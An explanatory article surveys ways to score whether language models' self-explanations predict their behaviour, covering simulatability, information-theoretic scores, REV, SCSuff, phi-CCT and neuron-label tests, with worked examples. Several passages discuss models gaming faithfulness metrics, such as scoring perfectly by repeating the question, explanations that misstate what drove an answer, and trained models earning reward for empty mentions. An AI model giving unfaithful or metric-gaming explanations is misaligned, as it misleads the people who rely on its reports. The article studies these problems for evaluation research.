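2. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 read the explanation and write follow-up questions that a reader should be able to predict the answers to.
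3. An observer works out which answer the explanation implies for each follow-up, or replies that they cannot guess.
4. The model answers the follow-ups.

*Simulation precision* is the share of the observer's predictions that are correct, leaving out follow-ups for which the observer made no prediction. In the first of two tasks, answering yes/no factual questions, three people judged each follow-up. In the second, choosing the more helpful of two replies to an online post, GPT-4 acted as the observer because it agreed with people about as well as they agreed with one another.

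Precision averaged 79.8% on the factual questions and 89.0% on the choice of replies. On the factual questions, GPT-4's explanations scored 81.1% when it reasoned before answering and 83.9% when it explained afterwards, while GPT-3.5's scored about 77% either way. As a check, Chen and colleagues made models justify the answer they had not chosen, and precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the measure can detect explanations that don't fit the model's behaviour. Precision had almost no correlation (0.01) with people's ratings of how plausible an explanation was.

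But the headline figures leave out every follow-up that the observers couldn't predict. The researchers report the share they could predict when they check the quality of the questions. Combining the two figures gives roughly these results:

| | Factual questions | Choice of replies |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-ups the observer could predict | 58.7% | 78.5% |
| Precision, other follow-ups dropped | 79.8% | 89.0% |
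| Others counted as consistent | 88% | 91% |
| Others counted as violations | 47% | 70% |
| Others given chance credit | 67% | 81% |

Even 58.7% may be too high for ordinary use, because the question writers were trying to produce predictable follow-ups.

The second measure in the study, *simulation generality*, is one minus the average similarity between pairs of follow-ups that the observer could predict. The researchers measured similarity in three ways, one of which was counting shared words. "Humans do not consume meat" is more general than "Muslims do not consume pork", because it settles a wider variety of questions.

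Generality in this sense is desirable and differs from permissiveness. A general explanation applies under broad conditions, while a permissive one allows many answers to the same question. "Humans do not consume meat" implies a definite answer to every question it applies to, so it gives the model more chances to contradict itself. "It depends" applies to every question but doesn't imply an answer to any, so the observer can't use it to predict the model's follow-up answers. It therefore has neither a precision nor a generality score.

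Generality also differs from coverage. If an observer can predict all ten follow-up questions but they are nearly identical, coverage is 100% and generality is close to zero. If the observer can predict only two of the ten, but those two are very different, coverage is low and generality is high. Neither measure guarantees accuracy, and in this study generality was almost unrelated to precision.

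A more recent experiment shows how much depends on the treatment of "cannot guess". Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, had language models predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions with and without its explanation. They reported the guess rate, the accuracy when guessing, and the overall accuracy with "cannot guess" counted as wrong. These are the results for GPT-4's step-by-step explanations, with GPT-4 writing the follow-ups and GPT-3.5 as the observer:

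| | Without explanation | With explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess rate | 56.6% | 91.4% | 34.8 points |
| Accuracy when guessing | 84.3% | 88.2% | about 4 points |
| Overall accuracy | 47.6% | 80.7% | 33.1 points |

If the accuracy when guessing had stayed at 84.3%, the higher guess rate would still have raised overall accuracy to about 77%, so nearly nine-tenths of the gain comes from the observer guessing more often. A researcher would report a gain of 4 points after dropping the silent cases, or about 16 after giving them chance credit.

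Making an observer more willing to guess is a real benefit only if the observer couldn't have guessed well without the explanation. Hong and Roth also tested 28 people, who had to choose yes or no every time. Across all types of follow-up, their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4% with the explanation, which could be chance, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. On follow-ups by GPT-4, they were right 46% of the time without the explanation and 47% with it. People and language models may use explanations differently, so this doesn't prove that the model's 33-point gain came mostly from confidence. Forcing the same model to guess every time would show whether it did.

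Mayne and colleagues require a prediction on every case, with and without the explanation, so no case is scored as silent. They also take their follow-ups from real data sets, partly because questions written by a language model can test the wrong thing. In an example from Chen and colleagues' study, a model's explanation is that a hummingbird weighs more than a pea, and the follow-up question is whether a pea would balance a dollar bill. To predict the answer, an observer needs the model's estimate of a dollar bill's weight, which isn't in the explanation.

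### Explanations that predict a set of texts

A model can word a summary in many ways, so no explanation lets a reader predict the exact text. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines an explanation's prediction as a set of outputs. In the notation used for stated rules, P(x) is the set a reader would expect for a new input x. Precision is the share of inputs for which the model's actual output belongs to P(x), which is the same as the consistency score on cases the explanation decides.

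A vague explanation would score very well on precision alone. If a model explains that its summaries "cover whatever matters most", a reader can rule out hardly any summary of the next article, so whatever the model writes will fall inside P(x). The definition prevents this by counting an input as simulatable only if P(x) is far smaller than the set of all possible outputs. The vague explanation fails this condition on every article, so it gets no score.

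Calling P(x) "far smaller" requires a sensible comparison, though. "The summary will be in English" excludes almost every possible string of characters but doesn't help someone who already expects English. The size of P(x) means more when an experimenter compares it with the set of summaries a competent writer might produce for the same article.

No one can list all the outputs in P(x), so Limpijankit and colleagues did not measure its size in their experiments. They used GPT-4 Turbo to split each explanation into separate points, such as "key event" or "relevant quotes". They counted an input as simulatable if all the points appeared in it, and measured precision as the share of the points that also appeared in the model's output.

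This substitute drops the size condition. Nearly every news story has a key event, and nearly every summary mentions it, so an explanation that lists "key event" gets credit for that point without revealing much about the model. The substitute also lets vague points make up for specific ones. Suppose an explanation makes two specific points and the summary includes one of them, for a precision of 50%. Adding "key event" and "main person involved" would probably raise the precision to 75%. Under the original definition, an extra requirement can only shrink P(x), so a summary that was outside P(x) stays outside it.

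The researchers tested GPT-4 Turbo on news summaries and medical advice, with people judging whether each point appeared.

| | News summaries | Medical advice |
|---|---|---|
| Simulatable inputs | 74 of 76 | 52 of 90 |
| Precision, explanation before output | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| Precision, explanation after output | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Generality | 0.52 and 0.49 | 0.20 and 0.26 |
| Explanations split correctly into points | 96% | 57% |

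A larger automatic evaluation of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 gave similar results, with precision between 0.66 and 0.93 for news and between 0.46 and 0.66 for medicine. Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that models explain themselves better on tasks that rely on skill than on those that rely on knowledge.

Vagueness could account for much of the difference. The instructions for news summaries told the model to mention only abstract themes, and warned that it would be "HEAVILY penalized if the explanation is too specific". The instructions for medical advice asked for specific recommendations, which a later answer can more easily omit. Errors in splitting up the medical explanations may also have lowered the medical scores. As a check, the researchers had the model write new outputs with its explanation in view, and precision rose to 1.00. This shows that outputs pass the test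 when they follow the explanation. Testing for vagueness requires checking whether outputs that ignore the explanation fail.

Chen and colleagues suggested a different test for generated text, in which an observer reads the explanation and picks the model's real output from a set that includes fakes. They advised choosing fakes that don't fit the explanation, so that the observer can find the real output if the model has been consistent. For the explanation "key event", however, those fakes would be summaries that omit the main news, and the observer could reject them even though the explanation is vague. If the fakes were good summaries of the same article by other models, "key event" would fit all of them, and the observer would have to guess.

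## How can entropy measure what a rule tells an observer?

If an explanation fits every candidate equally well, an observer who has read it still has to guess among them all. Entropy measures this remaining uncertainty in bits. An observer learns one bit from the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely.

Suppose a participant may call an apple red, white, pink or orange, and an observer thinks all four equally likely. The observer could identify the answer with two yes-or-no questions, each halving the options, so the observer starts with 2 bits of uncertainty. A rule that permits only "red" removes both bits. "Red or white" leaves one question, so it removes 1 bit. "It depends" permits all four colours, so it removes none. The number of bits removed is a natural measure of a rule's *informativeness*, meaning how much the rule narrows an observer's expectation of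 the response.

Information theorists call the uncertainty *entropy*. When each response has a probability p, the entropy is:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

An observer who expects "red" 70% of the time and "white" 30% of the time has an entropy of 0.88 bits. That is slightly less than the 1 bit of a fair coin, because guessing "red" usually works.

If all K responses are equally likely, a rule that permits the set of responses P(x) in case x removes log₂(K ÷ |P(x)|) bits of uncertainty. Unlike Selten's measure, this one falls more with the first extra permitted response than with later ones. With ten colour names, permitting two instead of one lowers it by a whole bit, while permitting nine instead of eight lowers it by only 0.17 bits.

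The drop in entropy can be a misleading measure when the observer considers some responses likelier than others. Suppose the observer is 97% sure of "red" and gives the other three colours 1% each, for an entropy of 0.24 bits. The participant then says, "I never call this one red." That leaves three equally likely colours, so the entropy rises to 1.6 bits. By this measure the rule's informativeness is negative, even though it excludes the response the observer was almost sure of. A better measure here is log₂(1 ÷ p), where p is the total probability the observer gave to the permitted responses before hearing the rule. Here p is 3%, so the rule conveys about 5.1 bits. When all responses are equally likely beforehand, the two calculations agree.

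### Content as what a sentence excludes

Carnap and Bar-Hillel (1952), in *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information*, used the same logarithm to measure how much a sentence says. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005) explains, they identified a sentence's content with the possible worlds in which it is false. They then defined two measures of the amount, where p is the share of possible worlds in which the sentence is true:

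cont = 1 − p

inf = log₂(1 ÷ p)

Their running example is a census of three people, a, b and c, that records only whether each is male or female and young or old, so it has 64 possible outcomes.

| Sentence | Outcomes it allows | cont | inf |
|---|---|---|---|
| a is a young man and b is a young woman | 4 | 0.94 | 4 bits |
| a is female | 32 | 0.50 | 1 bit |
| a is male or young, or b is female or young, or c is female or old | 63 | 0.02 | 0.02 bits |
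| a is male or a is not male | 64 | 0 | 0 bits |

The sentence with six alternatives looks detailed but excludes only one outcome, as does the participant's promise to use any of nine colour names out of ten.

When all responses are equally likely, a rule's cont is one minus its area, so Selten's r − a equals the rule's average cont minus its violation rate. Inf has the advantage of adding up across independent cases. If a rule specifies the results of two independent coin flips, its inf is 1 bit for each flip and 2 bits for the pair, while its cont is 0.5 for each flip but 0.75 for the pair.

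Neither measure depends on whether a statement is true. A contradiction is false in every possible world, so its cont is 1 and its inf is infinite. Carnap and Bar-Hillel accepted this, remarking that such a sentence is "too informative to be true". The philosopher Luciano Floridi rejected it and proposed a theory in which only true statements carry information. On Floridi's scale, tautologies and contradictions both have zero informativeness, which matches Selten's requirement that the two trivial theories get equal scores.

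A stated rule shouldn't have to be strictly true, though. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, exactly 200 people will attend an event. A caterer would learn more from the false forecast of 201 than from the true forecast of between 100 and 200. Similarly, if someone states a colour threshold of 60% but acts on one of 58%, the stated rule is false but very useful.

### Two ways to misuse the weights

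Since information is worth little when it is wrong, a scorer might count only the cases without violations and weight each by its informativeness. The weight is the number of bits the rule removes, as a share of the most it could remove:

w(x) = log₂(K ÷ |P(x)|) ÷ log₂ K

In the four-colour task, a case has a weight of 1 when the rule permits one colour, 0.5 when it permits two, and 0 when it permits all four. The scorer adds the weights of the cases where the response obeyed the rule. It must then divide this total, but neither of the two obvious divisors works.

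Dividing by the sum of all the weights gives an ordinary weighted average, but a rule that is right on one case and empty on nine others then gets a perfect score of 1. The nine empty cases have zero weight, so they add nothing to the total or the divisor. The intended penalty for vagueness therefore only excludes the vague cases. In the four-rule example, Rules B and C tie, just as they do when a scorer drops the silent trials.

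Dividing by the number of cases avoids this, and the rule that is right once in ten cases scores 0.1. But with two possible answers, this amounts to counting cases where the rule gives no answer as violations, so it rewards guessing too much. A rule that names one answer every time and is right half the time scores 0.5, while an empty rule scores 0, even though it leaves the observer no worse off. The weight treats each verdict as worth a full bit, which would be correct only if the observer could be sure the verdict was right.

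### Scoring a rule as a forecast

A logarithmic score repairs both faults. The scorer turns the rule into a forecast and asks how much probability it gave to the response that occurred. Let b(y) be the probability of response y under a baseline forecast made without the rule, and q(y) its probability for an observer who has the rule. The score in each case is:

log₂ q(y) − log₂ b(y)

The average includes every case. If the rule gives no guidance on a case, q and b are the same and the case scores 0, which does not count as a failure.

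Taken literally, a rule gives every excluded response a probability of zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. A single violation in 100 trials would then put the rule far below "it depends". The scorer has to set aside some probability ε for violations. If the permitted and excluded responses keep their relative baseline probabilities, the two possible scores are:

response obeys the rule: log₂[(1 − ε) ÷ b(permitted set)]

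response violates the rule: log₂[ε ÷ b(excluded responses)]

As ε approaches zero, the reward for obeying the rule approaches Carnap and Bar-Hillel's inf. In the four-colour task with ε at 10%, a rule that permits one colour scores 1.85 bits when the behaviour obeys it and −2.91 bits when the behaviour breaks it. A rule that permits two colours scores 0.85 and −2.32 bits.

The choice of ε strongly affects the score. The table gives the average score, in bits against a 50/50 baseline, for two rules that name one of two answers on every trial.

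| Probability set aside for a violation | Rule B, right on 80% of trials | A guess, right on 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.34 | −2.33 |
| 5% | 0.08 | −1.20 |
| 20% | 0.28 | −0.32 |
| 33% | 0.22 | −0.08 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |

Rule B scores highest when ε equals its actual violation rate, 20%. A scorer who assumes that people almost never break their own rules would conclude that Rule B is worse than no rule. The guess can't score above zero, whatever the value of ε. When there are two possible answers, compression gain, the stricter alternative to Selten's measure, is the same score with ε fixed at one-third.

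Picking the best ε after seeing the responses gives the rule an unfair advantage, so it is safer to estimate ε on some of the trials and score the rule on the others. The scorer should also cap ε at the probability that the baseline gave to the excluded responses. Above that cap, the forecast shifts probability towards responses that break the rule, and a rule that fails most of the time starts to earn credit.

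Choosing the baseline takes as much care as choosing ε. With ten colour buttons and a baseline that makes them equally likely, "red or white, depending on the apple" scores 2.32 bits and Rule B only 1.97, even with the best ε for each. The vague rule again gets credit for ruling out colours that nobody uses. Against a baseline of 70% "red" and 30% "white", the respondent's actual proportions, the vague rule scores 0 bits and Rule B scores 0.16.

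### Mutual information

A scorer can also skip the forecast and measure how closely the rule's verdicts and the responses go together. *Mutual information* is the amount by which knowing the verdict reduces the entropy of the response, on average:

I = H(response) − H(response, given the rule's verdict)

Suppose, as before, that Rule B predicts "red" on 70 trials and is right on 60, and predicts "white" on 30 and is right on 20. The observer has 0.88 bits of uncertainty before hearing a verdict. After a verdict of "red", 0.59 bits remain, and after "white", 0.92. The weighted average is 0.69, so the mutual information is 0.19 bits per trial.

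The table compares this with the logarithmic score, with ε set to each rule's actual violation rate and Rule C's verdicts assumed to be a representative half of Rule B's.

| Stated rule | Log score against 50/50 | Log score against 70/30 | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: decides every trial | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| C: decides half the trials | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| D: "always red" | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |
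| A: "it depends" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"Always red" has no mutual information with the responses, because a verdict that never changes can't distinguish one trial from another. Rule B does a little better here than in the 70/30 column because mutual information takes into account that "red" verdicts are right 86% of the time and "white" verdicts 67%, while the logarithmic score uses one value of ε for both.

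Mutual information, however, is as high for a rule the respondent always reverses as for one the respondent always keeps. If the respondent says "white" whenever the rule calls for "red" and the reverse, an observer with records of past behaviour can predict every answer by turning the rule around, but an observer who has only the stated rule would be wrong every time. A scorer therefore has to check the direction separately, for example by confirming that the logarithmic score is positive with ε below the ceiling. With ε at 20%, a reversed Rule B scores −0.92 against a 50/50 baseline.

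Estimates of mutual information also tend to be too high when there are few trials for the number of possible answers. Over 100 trials, random responses appear to carry less than a hundredth of a bit when there are two answers, but more than half a bit when both the rule and the respondent use ten colour names about equally. Shuffling the responses many times and recalculating shows how much of the estimate is due to chance.

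### New information in an explanation

Carnap and Bar-Hillel meant their measures for an ideal receiver who knows all of logic and mathematics. For such a receiver, the sentence "17 × 19 = 323" carries no information. People and language models, however, may fail to work out what a long explanation implies. V-information allows for this by counting only the information that a specified family of models can use. *RORA* (2024) uses this framework to evaluate written explanations and describes it as measuring usable information under computational constraints. If the family contains every possible function, V-information becomes ordinary mutual information.

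Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, applied it to explanations of single answers, using models that are now several generations old. They compare each explanation with a deliberately vacuous one, which turns the question and its answer into a statement. For the question of where to keep mushrooms fresh, the vacuous explanation is that mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator. The researchers trained two copies of T5 Large, a language model from Google, to produce the answer. One copy, g′, sees only the vacuous explanation b. The other, g, also sees the real explanation r. For an answer y:

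REV = log g(y, given r and b) − log g′(y, given b)

This is the logarithmic score with a trained model as the observer and a vacuous restatement as the baseline. A score near zero means the explanation adds nothing to the restatement, and a negative score means the observer gives the correct answer a lower probability with the explanation than with the restatement.

The researchers scored explanations written by people and by a T5 model for three sets of commonsense questions (ECQA, CoS-E and QuaRTz) and for e-SNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

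| Data set | People, correct answer | Model, correct answer | Model, explaining after its own answer | Model, explaining before its own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| CoS-E | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| QuaRTz | 1.39 | 1.37 | 1.34 | 1.02 |
| e-SNLI | 0.075 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.005 |

The e-SNLI scores are the best evidence that REV detects vacuity outside constructed examples. Chen, Brahman and colleagues report that most explanations in that set, including those written by people, follow a template such as "A implies B" and contain no reasoning. On ECQA, REV also gave low scores to the deliberately vacuous explanations, while two older measures, LAS and RQ, scored them quite highly. LAS and RQ measure how much an explanation improves a model's accuracy in predicting the answer, so an explanation that gives the answer away can score well.

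Crowdworkers also judged whether explanations of 230 ECQA questions justified the answer and how much information they added. REV ranked the four sources of explanations in the same order as the crowdworkers did, but LAS and RQ reversed the order of the model's two kinds of explanation for its own answers. On 250 explanations by GPT-3, REV matched human judgements of whether the explanation supported the answer 80% of the time. LAS and RQ gave positive scores to only 35% and 23% of these explanations, and zero to more than half, often because the answer could be predicted from the question alone.

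The size of a REV score is harder to interpret than its rank. QuaRTz questions have two possible answers, so random guessing is right 50% of the time. The average score can reach 1.39 only if the evaluator with the vacuous explanation typically gave the correct answer a probability below 40%, whichever base the logarithm has. Part of the score may therefore reflect a weak baseline evaluator rather than information in the explanation. Scores also depend on the evaluators' architecture and on the explanations used to train them.

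"It depends" would probably get a REV score close to zero, since the phrase doesn't help a model identify any particular answer. But REV can't establish that a more specific rule is true of the respondent's behaviour, because it only measures whether the explanation supports the answer that came with it. GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA had average REV scores of 0.92 and 0.99 on their step-by-step reasoning, yet their accuracy was 77% and 59%. An explanation can strongly support a wrong answer, and a stated rule can strongly support one answer even if the model abandons the rule on the next question. To test a stated rule, an experimenter would have to give the evaluators new cases and compare their predictions with and without the rule.

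A related measure by Zhao and Daumé, in *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness*, shows whether an explanation supports or opposes a prediction, which mutual information does not. It extends weight of evidence, which compares how probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true and if it is false. By this measure, more than 62% of the language-model explanations they analysed were not consistent with the prediction. "It depends" would have a weight near zero, because a respondent could say it just as easily after either answer.

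### Would other inputs with this explanation get the same answer?

A researcher can check what happens in other cases that an explanation fits, instead of asking whether the explanation points to its own answer. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (2026) describes one such measure, which Dasgupta and colleagues proposed. Their *sufficiency*, like an anchor's precision, is the share of cases fitting the explanation that get the original output.

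On its own, this share still gives credit to an empty rule. "It depends" applies to every drawing, so in the four-rule example its sufficiency is 70% for a "red" answer and 30% for a "white" one, which averages to 58% over the 100 answers. A scorer needs to subtract what the mix of answers would produce without the rule.

For explanations in free text, it is less clear which other cases an explanation applies to. Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026), in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, have the model decide this itself. Their measure, SCSuff (short for self-consistent sufficiency), works as follows:

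1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. Given the explanation, the model writes other inputs that could have the same explanation.
3. The model answers each of the new inputs.
4. The researchers compare the distribution of the new answers with that of the original answer.

If the explanation contains everything that mattered to the answer, the distributions should match. The choice of inputs can change the verdict, and Nguyen and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable unless the model gives the same output to every input that shares an explanation. Otherwise, the explanation can be sufficient for one distribution of inputs and insufficient for another. For example, "I called it red because it is an apple" may look sufficient if the other apples are mostly red, but not if half of them are white.

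The researchers found that explanations were generally insufficient, even though the model wrote the inputs. This ought to favour the model, because it is tested only on cases it considers relevant. The scores were only weakly related to a model's size, accuracy or output entropy, so the problem doesn't seem to be fading as models improve. Where targeted tests were possible, such as adding a hint to a question and checking whether the explanation mentions it, SCSuff's results agreed with theirs. The researchers could also predict the highest and lowest scores from the model's internal state at the final token.

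SCSuff should detect a vacuous rule if the model writes varied inputs. Suppose a model answers like the respondent in the four-rule example and explains each answer with "it depends on the apple". If the new inputs resemble the original 100 drawings, 70% of the new answers will be "red" whatever the first answer was. The average mismatch between a definite first answer and this mix is 0.88 bits, the full entropy of the responses. Rule B's verdicts would reduce the mismatch to 0.69 bits, and the difference of 0.19 bits is the mutual information calculated above.

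The test can miss an empty explanation if the model generates inputs that are too similar. Given the explanation "it depends on the apple", a model that has just seen a mostly red apple might write ten more descriptions of mostly red apples. It would call them all red, and the explanation would pass. The explanation would also pass for a model that answers "red" to everything, because the input doesn't affect the answer and there is nothing left to explain. An experimenter can guard against narrow inputs by running the same test on a deliberately vacuous explanation and checking that it fails.

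## Which measures notice a rule that names too many factors?

A respondent who wants to sound more forthcoming than "it depends on the apple" can list everything that might matter: "I consider colour, shape, context, lighting and what the object usually looks like." The list doesn't specify how these factors lead to an answer, so it permits both "red" and "white" for every drawing and has an area of 1. But it does imply that changing anything not on the list should leave the answer the same, which an experimenter can test. Each added factor weakens that claim, and a list of every possible factor doesn't rule out any behaviour.

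### Influence against mention

To test such a list, an experimenter changes one thing at a time and records whether the answer changes and whether the explanation mentions what changed. Here is an invented result for 100 changes, 20 of which altered the answer:

| | Changed the answer | Made no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned | 14 (true positives, TP) | 8 (false positives, FP) |
| Not mentioned | 6 (false negatives, FN) | 72 (true negatives, TN) |

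The Counterfactual Test, which Pepa Atanasova and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses only the first column. It inserts a word into a question for a language model and, if the model's answer changes, checks whether the explanation mentions the word. The score here is 14 ÷ 20, or 70%. An explanation that mentioned all 100 inserted words would score 100%, because the test doesn't count the 80 that didn't change the answer.

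Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, prove that a model can get a perfect score on this test by answering at random and repeating the whole question as its explanation. They call a measure "gameable" to the extent that a model can score well on it when what its explanations mention is statistically unrelated to what influenced its answers.

Their first remedy is phi-CCT, the correlation between influence and mention when each is simply yes or no:

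phi-CCT = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √[(TP + FP) × (TP + FN) × (TN + FP) × (TN + FN)]

For the table above, this is (14 × 72 − 8 × 6) ÷ √(22 × 20 × 80 × 78) = 960 ÷ 1,657, or about 0.58. Longer lists do worse:

| Explanation | Influential changes mentioned | Other changes mentioned | Counterfactual Test | phi-CCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| selective | 14 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 70% | 0.58 |
| names almost everything | 19 of 20 | 76 of 80 | 95% | 0 |
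| names everything | 20 of 20 | 80 of 80 | 100% | undefined |

The last score is undefined because the explanation mentions every factor. TN and FN are therefore both zero, and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Software often skips undefined values when it averages scores, which would drop the emptiest explanations from the average. A scorer can avoid this by deciding beforehand to count undefined scores as zero, as Blandfort and Pawar did with constant predictions.

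### Brief and detailed explanations

Siegel and colleagues tested 75 models from 13 families, all now several generations old. The models answered questions from e-SNLI, ECQA and ComVE, a data set in which the task is to pick which of two sentences violates common sense. The researchers inserted random adjectives and adverbs, kept the 5% of insertions that sounded most natural, and tested 20,000 of these on each data set.

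In one case, Qwen 2.5 72B had to judge whether a passage about a man sweeping the ground implied that he was outdoors. Describing a building in the passage as "greyish" changed its answer from "neutral" to "yes". Its explanation mentioned the sweeping but not the building.

The researchers also asked the instruction-tuned models for explanations of different lengths, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive". Longer explanations tend to mention more insertions, both those that mattered and those that didn't. Phi-CCT scores were higher for concise explanations, mainly because influential insertions were rare. On ComVE, only 1.4% of insertions changed Qwen 2.5 72B's answer, so even a low rate of unnecessary mentions produced many more false positives than true positives.

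The next table shows how much this can matter. It holds invented mention rates fixed and varies the share of changes that influence the answer.

| Explanations | Influential changes mentioned | Other changes mentioned | phi-CCT if 50% are influential | phi-CCT if 1.4% are influential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| detailed | 70% | 10% | 0.61 | 0.23 |
| brief | 40% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.28 |

The detailed explanations score higher than the brief ones when half the changes matter, and lower when few do. The experimenter's choice of changes can therefore determine which model looks more faithful.

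Siegel and colleagues' second measure, F-AUROC, avoids this. It plots each level of detail as a point, with the share of uninfluential changes mentioned on the horizontal axis and the share of influential ones on the vertical axis. It then adds points for mentioning nothing and mentioning everything, and draws a convex boundary over all the points. The score is the area under this boundary, which ranges from 0.5 to 1.

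Together, the brief and detailed explanations in the table give an F-AUROC of 0.81, regardless of how many changes are influential. With only one level of detail, F-AUROC is 0.5 plus half the difference between the two mention rates, which gives 0.80 for the detailed explanations and 0.69 for the brief ones. An explanation that names everything or nothing has an F-AUROC of 0.5, whereas its phi-CCT is undefined.

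F-AUROC measures what a model can do across several prompts, not how good any one explanation is. A model that normally lists every factor would still score 0.69 if it gave the brief explanations when told to be concise. To judge a particular stated rule, a scorer needs that rule's two mention rates.

Phi-CCT accounted for 92% of the variation in the older correlation measure from *The Probabilities Also Matter*, which uses how much the model's answer probabilities change. The Counterfactual Test accounted for only 9%, so ignoring unnecessary mentions makes a large difference to the results. Larger models within a family did better on F-AUROC. Siegel and colleagues warn that this trend may not hold when a model has something to hide, since on commonsense questions the plausible explanation is often also the true one.

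All these scores depend on what counts as a mention. The researchers looked for the inserted word or another word with the same stem, which catches a model that copies the question. But "lighting" doesn't match "dim", so this method might find no mentions in the list at the start of this section. A more generous judge might accept "context" as covering any change, and so decide that the same list mentions every change. The experimenter should decide which changes each factor covers before seeing any answers.

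### Training models to mention only what matters

Over-mention is a more serious problem when developers train on the score. A model rewarded for its score on the Counterfactual Test could learn to repeat every question in full. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (July 2026), Cheah, Siegel and colleagues instead gave a model a reward of 1 for mentioning an influential change or leaving out an uninfluential one, and 0 otherwise. Half the changes in their data were influential, so a model that always or never mentioned the change would average 0.5.

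They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on either random words or hints, such as a remark that the user's teacher favoured a particular wrong answer. On new questions from the same data sets, phi-CCT rose as follows:

| Model | Random words | Hints |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.05 to 0.54 | 0.04 to 0.66 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.21 to 0.40 | 0.06 to 0.61 |

Some of the gain may instead come from shifts in the models' answers during training, because the researchers used answers from before training to work out which changes were influential.

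Cheah and colleagues only partly checked for over-mention. They tested whether explanations had started to copy the question, and found no significant increase in copying among cases where the model correctly mentioned an influential change. Explanations also became shorter. But over-mention would show up mainly in cases where the change was not influential, and they do not discuss false-positive rates before and after training.

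The phi-CCT scores limit how many uninfluential changes the model could have mentioned. If half the test changes were influential, a score of 0.66 means the model mentioned at most about 39% of the uninfluential ones, and a score of 0.40 means it mentioned at most 72%.

The reward also gave credit for mentions that explained nothing. In one example, a model had to choose what Remy, who is in a hurry to give directions, will want to do next. Inserting "tutorially" into one option, "give directions in an tutorially organized fashion", made the model switch to a different option. After training, the model explained that Remy wouldn't worry about organizing the directions "in a tutorially fashion". This earned full reward because it contained the word, although a reader wouldn't learn that the word had changed the answer.

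### Labels that are too broad for a neuron

The closest controlled test of whether measures penalize overly general rules comes from research on single neurons in artificial networks. Researchers often label a neuron with a short description of the inputs that activate it. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that responds to pictures of two dogs and a cat, but not to a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. The right label is "pet", since "animal" is too broad and "dog" is too narrow.

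*Recall* is the share of activating inputs that the label covers, and *precision* is the share of covered inputs that activate the neuron. "Pet" and "animal" both have a recall of 1, so recall doesn't distinguish them. "Pet" has a precision of 1, but "animal" has a precision of 0.5 because only half the animals activate the neuron. "Dog" also has a precision of 1, so precision alone favours labels that are too narrow.

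Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests for any measure. The *extra-labels test* adds random inputs to a correct label until it covers twice as many. If the original label was perfect, the new one has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5. The *missing-labels test* instead removes half the inputs at random, which gives a recall of 0.5 and a precision of 1. A measure should score both altered labels lower than the original.

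The researchers tried 18 measures on real units from vision and language models and on simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly. To pass, a measure had to fall by more than 0.001 on a 0-to-1 scale for over 90% of the neurons in every test. The table covers 11 of the measures. Its second column is calculated from the formulas and simulations. It shows what a label twice as broad as it should be would score for a neuron active on 1% of inputs, when a perfect label scores 1.

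| Measure | Score of the broad label | Real units whose score fell with extra labels | Real units whose score fell with missing labels | Passes both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1.00 | 0% | 99% | no |
| Accuracy | 0.99 | 70% | 24% | no |
| Balanced accuracy | above 0.99 | 54% | 99% | no |
| AUC (area under the ROC curve) | above 0.99 | 59% | 95% | no |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | above 0.99 | 60% | 88% | no |
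| Precision | 0.50 | 100% | 46% | no |
| F1 | 0.67 | 100% | 94% | yes |
| Intersection over union | 0.50 | 100% | 94% | yes |
| AUPRC (area under the precision-recall curve) | 0.50 | 99% | 96% | yes |
| Cosine similarity | 0.71 | 99% | 99% | yes |
| Correlation | 0.70 | 100% | 99% | yes |

Of the other seven, five failed at least one test and two gave inconclusive results.

The formulas explain the pattern. In this setting, a true positive is an input that the label covers and that activates the neuron:

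recall = TP ÷ (TP + FN)

accuracy = (TP + TN) ÷ all inputs

F1 = 2 × TP ÷ (2 × TP + FP + FN)

intersection over union = TP ÷ (TP + FP + FN)

Recall ignores false positives, so a label can cover any number of extra inputs without lowering its score. Accuracy counts false positives, but they barely change the score when most inputs are true negatives. If a neuron is active on 10 inputs out of 1,000, a label that covers those 10 and 10 others is still right about 990. Balanced accuracy and AUC have the same weakness, because they divide the false positives by the large number of inactive inputs. F1 and intersection over union leave out true negatives, so the same label scores only 0.67 on F1 and 0.5 on intersection over union.

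Correlation detects an overly broad label on an ordinary sample but not on a top-and-random sample, in which half the inputs strongly activate the neuron. Researchers often use top-and-random samples for language models because they need fewer inputs, but these samples contain few of the inputs that would show that a label is too broad. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a unit that responds to the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop", but a description covering every "stop" still got a high score.

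Adding inputs at random may seem artificial, so Oikarinen and colleagues also replaced some labels with real broader categories from a dictionary of word relationships. Some percentages changed a lot (balanced accuracy rose from 0% to 65% on these neurons), but every measure that had failed still failed.

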